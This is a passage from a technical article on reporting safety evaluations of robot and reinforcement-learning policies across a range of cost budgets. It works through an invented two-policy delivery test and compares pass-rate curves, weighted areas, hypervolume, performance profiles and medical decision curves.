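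| 22 | 70% | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| 24 | 70% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 28 | 70% | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| 31 | 70% | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| 35 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |

A has the higher pass rate at every budget below 22. The policies tie from 22 up to 24, and B is ahead from there up to 60. The curve also gives percentiles. The smallest budget that covers 80% of rollouts is 24 for B and 35 for A.

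The curve doesn't show how well the robot did its job. In two of A's three clean rollouts, the robot delivered at most one parcel, so it may have avoided the circles by hardly moving. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for VLA policies, checks for this by looking for safe failures in which the robot never touched anything. Their share was zero in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and task suite and at most 7.2% in the others, so inaction did not inflate the safety scores.

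The curve also barely reflects how large the worst cost is. If A's last rollout had a cost of 1,000 instead of 60, A's average cost would rise from 16 to 110, but its curve would change by only 10 percentage points, and only at budgets of 60 and above. An evaluator should therefore report the average and highest costs next to the curve.

Some recent papers examine the upper end of the cost distribution. *SHAPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for safer exploration, plots episode costs and reports that the method reduces the highest ones, citing the 95th percentile for one simulated robot and the 80th for another. Reporting one percentile still requires a choice, just as setting a budget does, but a complete curve lets readers look up whichever they prefer.

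### OmniSafe's plots and the missing outliers

The documentation for OmniSafe, a software library from Peking University, includes a case study of seven algorithms on four tasks, with ten million training steps and five random seeds. Each plot shows the distribution of costs across all training episodes, with a dashed line at the cost limit. Less of P3O's distribution lies above the limit than PPOLag's, so the documentation describes P3O as safer, with slightly less reward.

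These plots show much more than an average would. They cover all of training, including the early episodes when the policy had learned very little. This makes them useful for judging how much unsafe behaviour occurred during training, but they don't describe the finished policies.

A more serious problem is that the plots omit data points beyond three standard deviations. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, 90 episodes have no cost and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so a cost of 100 lies exactly on the boundary and stays in the plot. If only 9 of the 100 episodes have a cost of 100, the boundary falls to about 95, so the filter removes all nine and the policy appears never to have entered a hazard.

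A higher cost in the bad episodes would not stop the filter from removing them, because it also increases the standard deviation. When costs take only two values, the filter removes the episodes with the higher cost whenever they make up fewer than 10% of the total, however high that cost is. This can change whether the average is within budget. If 97 episodes have no cost and 3 have a cost of 1,000, the average is 30, which is over a budget of 25, but filtering reduces it to zero.

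Plots of cost should include outliers unless they are likely to be measurement errors. In a simulator that counts steps inside a hazard, a cost of 1,000 usually means that the robot spent the whole rollout there, which is what a safety test is meant to find. The case study also compares algorithms by their largest violations, which it calls "Extremes", and readers cannot check these against plots without the outliers. If a few huge costs make a plot hard to read, the designer could use a logarithmic axis, or cut the axis off and print the number of rollouts beyond it.

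### Success within the budget

A second curve counts a rollout only if it stays within the budget and completes the task:

$$\hat G(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S_i\,\mathbf 1[C_i\le d],$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the invented test, B overtakes A at a budget of 20 on this curve, compared with 24 on the pass-rate curve. At a budget of 20, the two curves disagree. A stays within the budget more often (70% against 60%), but B more often succeeds within it (50% against 40%).

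An idle policy scores zero on this measure, which removes the main weakness of the pass rate. When both curves are drawn in one chart, the gap between them shows how often the robot stayed within the budget but failed the task. At a budget of 25, this gap is 30 percentage points for A and 20 for B.

A failed rollout affects the success curve in the same way whether its cost is 60 or zero. This can hide a lot of harm, because *SafeVLA-Bench* found that failed rollouts violated a safety requirement far more often than successful ones. The curve also leaves out partial success, such as the four parcels A delivered at a cost of 50. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for hard constraints, instead uses a graded score called "safe reward", which is the average return after setting the return of every episode with a violation to zero. An evaluator can extend this to any budget $d$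 by setting only the returns of episodes that cost more than $d$ to zero. The safe reward at a budget of zero is 0.6 parcels for A and none for B. At 25, it is 2.4 for A and 3.7 for B.

VLA studies often report only the two ends of this curve, success at zero cost and success at any cost. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a method that, at most once per rollout, compares the robot's next action with up to two alternatives. The method simulates four continuations of each action and picks the action most likely to lead to success at zero cost. On a fetching task, this raised success at zero cost from 27.91% to 30.23%, while overall success stayed at 58.72%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 172 episodes, in which case the gain is only four episodes. The points between the two ends would show whether the other successes went slightly or far over a budget of zero.

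### The best reward at each budget

A designer choosing among finished policies may want to know how much reward each budget allows. The best-reward curve answers this with

$$R^*(d)=\max\{J_R(\pi): J_C(\pi)\le d\},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the tested policies. To draw it, plot each policy's average reward against its average cost and, at each budget, take the highest reward at or to the left of it. In the invented test, neither policy qualifies below a budget of 16. From 16 up to 20 the best reward is A's 3.5 parcels, and from 20 upwards it is B's 4.7.

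This curve shows how much reward the operator would give up under a stricter budget, but it is based on averages. A wins at budgets between 16 and 20 even though some of its rollouts have costs of 35, 50 and 60. If the operator instead requires 80% of rollouts to be within the budget, A never wins, because neither policy qualifies below 24 and B wins at every budget from 24 up.

The steps also understate the average reward an operator could obtain. An operator could leave the robot parked in a random fifth of rollouts and run B in the rest. This is an unusual way to make a robot safer, but it gives an average reward of 3.76 at an average cost of 16, which is more than A's 3.5 at the same average cost.

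If the points come from retraining one method at several budgets, return should be plotted against the measured cost, not the target budget. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) retrained a Lagrangian baseline on a simulated racing task with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, using one seed. The return was about 63.8 each time, and the cost was always between 40.7 and 46.5, so none of the three policies met its budget. Plotting the returns against the targets would hide this and suggest that a return of 63.8 is achievable at a budget of 15.

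### A table at budgets fixed in advance

Many readers want a few numbers that they can quote and compare. For the invented test, budgets of 5, 15, 25 and 50 give:

| Measure | 5 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: within budget | 60% | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| B: within budget | 0% | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| A: succeeds within budget | 30% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| B: succeeds within budget | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
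| Average cost within budget | neither | neither | both | both |
| Best average reward | none | none | B, 4.7 | B, 4.7 |

The table shows that both orders reverse between 15 and 25, but not exactly where. It also misses the only budgets at which A wins on average reward, from 16 up to 20. These gaps matter less if the budgets come from real requirements, since a table only needs to cover budgets somebody might use. An evaluator who tests at several budgets should print a column for each, rather than average normalized cost across them as DSRL did with its three budgets.

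### An area is an average over budgets

It is tempting to reduce a curve to one number by measuring the area under it. The height of the success curve at each budget is the share of rollouts that succeed within that budget, so the area, divided by the width of the range, is the average of those shares. Any such average gives each budget a weight, whether or not the evaluator has thought about it. With weights $w(d)$ that add up to 1, the score is

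$$\int \hat G(d)\,w(d)\,dd=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S_i\,W(C_i),\qquad W(C)=\int_C^\infty w(u)\,du.$$

Each successful rollout therefore earns the total weight of the budgets it would pass.

Suppose one evaluator draws the success curves for A and B on an ordinary axis from 1 to 60, and another draws them over the same range on a logarithmic axis. Both measure the area as a share of the whole chart:

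| Axis from 1 to 60 | Weight of a budget | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | equal | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| Logarithmic | proportional to $1/d$ | 34.5% | 22.3% |

With the same rollouts and range, B ranks first on the ordinary axis and A ranks first on the logarithmic one. Budgets below about 7.7, where B never passes, make up half of the logarithmic axis but only about 11% of the ordinary one. A success with a cost of 20 gets 68% of the possible weight on the ordinary axis and only 27% on the logarithmic one.

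The area under the pass-rate curve has a different drawback. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 60, it is just the average cost in another form. The area above the curve equals the average cost, so the share of the chart below the curve is 1 minus the average cost divided by 60, which is 73% for A and 67% for B.

Some published scores are weighted areas even though their formulas do not mention a range of budgets. *ForesightSafety-VLA* calculates a safety-adjusted success rate, in which a success without a hard violation counts as $e^{-\lambda x}$, where $x$ is its cost per step. Since

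$$e^{-\lambda x}=\int_x^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda u}\,du,$$

the score is an area under a success-within-budget curve in which a budget of $u$ per step has the weight $\lambda e^{-\lambda u}$. The benchmark uses $\lambda=1$, so half the weight falls on budgets below about 0.69 per step. Whether that is strict depends on the scale of the costs. If no rollout costs more than 0.06 per step, as in the parcel test, the score reduces a success by less than 6%. *ForesightSafety-VLA* sensibly treats the score as secondary and bases its main analysis on the shares of safe and unsafe successes and failures, along with total cost and time at risk.

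### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume comes from multi-objective optimization, where researchers look for good compromises between competing goals. With two goals, it is the area of all combinations that at least one solution matches or beats, up to a chosen reference point. For reward and cost, the reference point is the highest cost and the lowest reward that count. If the lowest reward is zero, the hypervolume is the area under the best-reward curve.

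Policy A alone has a hypervolume of $3.5\times(D-16)$ and B alone has one of $4.7\times(D-20)$, where $D$ is the reference cost and is at least 20. At $D=25$, A ranks first with 31.5 against 23.5. At $D=60$, B ranks first with 188 against 154. B overtakes A at about $D=31.7$, so the choice of reference cost can decide which policy ranks first. The choice of reference reward can also change the ranking. If only reward above 3 parcels counts, B already ranks first at $D=25$, with 8.5 against 4.5.

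*Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator controls* (2025) normalizes the hypervolume by dividing it by the area between a reference point and an ideal point, then multiplying by 100. The paper's two goals are to reduce a particle accelerator's heat load and how often it trips. For three of its problems, the paper reuses both points from an earlier study. This makes the scores comparable, as a shared budget does, but does not justify the choice of points.

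A high hypervolume can also come from a few good policies with large gaps between them. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reporting it together with sparsity, which sums the squared gaps between neighbouring policies for each goal and divides by the number of gaps. For A and B, this is $4^2+1.2^2=17.44$. Measuring cost in tens of steps instead of single steps shrinks the cost gap from 4 to 0.4, which reduces the sparsity to 1.6. Sparsity therefore adds information about gaps but also introduces another hidden weighting, between cost and reward.

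### Performance profiles in reinforcement learning

Researchers who compare ordinary rewards already use a similar curve. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend performance profiles, which they adapted from tests of optimization software. For $M$ tasks with $N$ training runs each, the profile is

$$\hat F_X(\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_{m,n}>\tau],$$

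where $x_{m,n}$ is the normalized score of run $n$ on task $m$. It gives the share of runs with a score above $\tau$, so it mirrors the cost distribution curve, with high scores taking the place of low costs.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the profiles of two methods often cross on benchmarks with many tasks, so neither method stochastically dominates the other. On a set of Atari games, for example, IQN appeared better than Rainbow at scores of 2 and above, but worse below that. They also found that the ranking of algorithms changed with the summary used, such as the median or the interquartile mean. Both findings are very similar to the results for different cost budgets.

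Each data point in a performance profile is a whole training run, whose score may already be an average over many episodes. A cost curve built from such averages would not show the very high-cost episodes that Tetteh and Fleming found for CPO despite its low average cost. Evaluators should therefore build cost curves from individual rollouts and record the seed for each one.

The second change concerns outliers. One run with an extremely high score can move the profile by at most $1/(MN)$ at any point, which Agarwal and colleagues count as an advantage. This limit keeps a lucky run from distorting a comparison of game scores, but in a safety test the extreme rollout may be the most important one.

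Costs are also harder to combine across tasks, because the tasks may use different units. An evaluator can put them on one axis by dividing each cost by its task's budget and plotting the share of rollouts at or below each normalized cost. The combined curve then depends on every task's budget, so a separate curve for each task is the safer choice.

### Decision curves in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem when a statistical model predicts a patient's risk of disease. They need a threshold above which they will act, and reasonable doctors and patients disagree about it. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed plotting a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds. If doctors act when the predicted risk is at least $p_t$, the net benefit is

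$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The last fraction comes from the relative harms of the two mistakes. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would have a biopsy only if his cancer risk were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use an example in which one man in ten has a serious prostate cancer. A diagnostic test detects 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. At a threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is equivalent to finding 3 cancers per 100 men without any unnecessary biopsies, while biopsying everyone has a net benefit of zero. Below a threshold of about 7%, biopsying everyone is better, and at 5% its net benefit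 is 5.3 per 100 men, against 3.5 for the test.

Their advice on such a reversal applies directly to cost budgets. Investigators should first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds, based on the harms involved, and then check whether one option is best throughout it. If the best option changes within the range, they should conclude that the model's benefit is unproven or depends on particular preferences. Vickers and colleagues call it a fundamental misunderstanding to pick the threshold at which a model looks best.

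Unlike a medical threshold, which determines how much one kind of harm counts against another, a cost budget does not determine how many parcels a step in a hazard circle is worth. A closer equivalent of a decision curve would plot reward minus $w$ times cost for a range of exchange rates $w$. This gives $3.5-16w$ for A, $4.7-20w$ for B and zero for the idle policy, which corresponds to treating nobody. B ranks first if a step in a circle is worth less than 0.235 parcels, and the idle policy ranks first above that. A does not rank first at any exchange rate, even though it does at budgets from 16 up to 20.

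The problem with areas also arises in medical statistics. In *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, Talluri and Shete (2016) point out that the unweighted area treats all thresholds in the range as equally common among patients, which is rarely true. They estimate how common each threshold is from the predicted risks and the doctors' recorded decisions, then weight the area by those estimates. In one of their simulations, this identified the better of two models 53% of the time, compared with 31% for the standard method.

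Applying the same idea to robots would require records of the budgets that operators use. Benchmark designers could start by asking operators of warehouses, hospitals and factories which budgets they would accept. Until someone collects such data, a weighting over budgets is a guess, and the full curve is more informative than a summary of it.

### Someone still has to decide

A company that wants to use a delivery robot needs a budget, and perhaps a required pass rate, as well as the curve. If it requires 95% of rollouts to cost at most 25, it should reject both A and B, whose pass rates are 70% and 80%. The curve lets another company with a different requirement use the same test.

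Reporting results across a range of budgets can also show whether a disagreement about the budget affects the choice of policy. If the company's engineers propose budgets between 25 and 50, B has the better pass rate and success rate throughout that range, so they can choose between the policies without agreeing on a budget. If their proposals range from 15 to 25, they need to agree on a budget first.

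A more worrying objection is that averaging over a range of budgets gives researchers more ways to favor their own method. For example, ranges of 0 to 60 and 20 to 60 could both seem reasonable. A has the higher average pass rate over the first range (73%, against 67% for B), but B has the higher average over the second (94%, against 79% for A).

Naming the budgets before testing prevents researchers from choosing them after they see the results. This works best if they publish a dated list with a reason for each budget. A conventional budget such as 25 can stay on the list for comparison with older work. But a team that knows from pilot runs where its method does well can still choose budgets that favor it in advance. The full curve should therefore run from zero to the highest cost observed, so that no budget is left out.

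If researchers release the cost of every rollout, anyone can repeat the comparison at other budgets. A table covering 8 algorithms, 18 tasks and 5 seeds, with 100 rollouts for each combination, has 72,000 rows and takes up only a few megabytes. Agarwal and colleagues published all their individual runs and urged others to do the same. Ji and colleagues announced in the OmniSafe paper that they would release the raw data from their checks of the algorithms. Costs for each step would be even more useful, because other researchers could then also change the discount factor or the episode length.

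Retraining takes the most computation. A study of 5 methods on 8 tasks with 5 seeds needs 200 training runs, and repeating it at four budgets takes 800. Researchers can first use re-scoring to find the tasks where the order of two methods is in doubt, then retrain only those methods at the lowest and highest budgets on the list. This saves computation but could miss a method that improves a great deal under a different target.

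Researchers should label each result as coming from re-scoring or retraining. Otherwise, a reader who sees "B, budget 5: 0%" could easily blame the training method, even if B's designer trained it for a budget of 25.

### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for the invented test, assuming both policies were trained for a budget of 25. The intervals for average cost use Student's t-distribution, which is only roughly accurate for ten rollouts with costs as skewed as A's.

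| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cost | 1 per step inside a hazard circle, plain sum over 1,000 steps |
| Budgets chosen before testing | 25 for the verdict, as in earlier work; 5, 15 and 50 for comparison |
| Training | one policy each, target budget 25 |
| Test | 10 rollouts per policy, all included |
| Average reward | A 3.5 parcels, B 4.7 |
| Average cost, with 95% interval | A 16 (0 to 32.6), B 20 (15.5 to 24.5) |
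| Highest cost | A 60, B 31 |
| Within 25, with 95% interval | A 70% (35% to 93%), B 80% (44% to 97%) |
| Succeeds within 25 | A 40%, B 60% |
| Curves from 0 to 60 | B overtakes A at 24 on pass rate and at 20 on success within budget |
| Source of results at other budgets | re-scoring only |
| Data release | one row per rollout with policy, seed, target budget, cost, reward, success and length |
| Verdict on average cost at 25 | A undecided, B passes |
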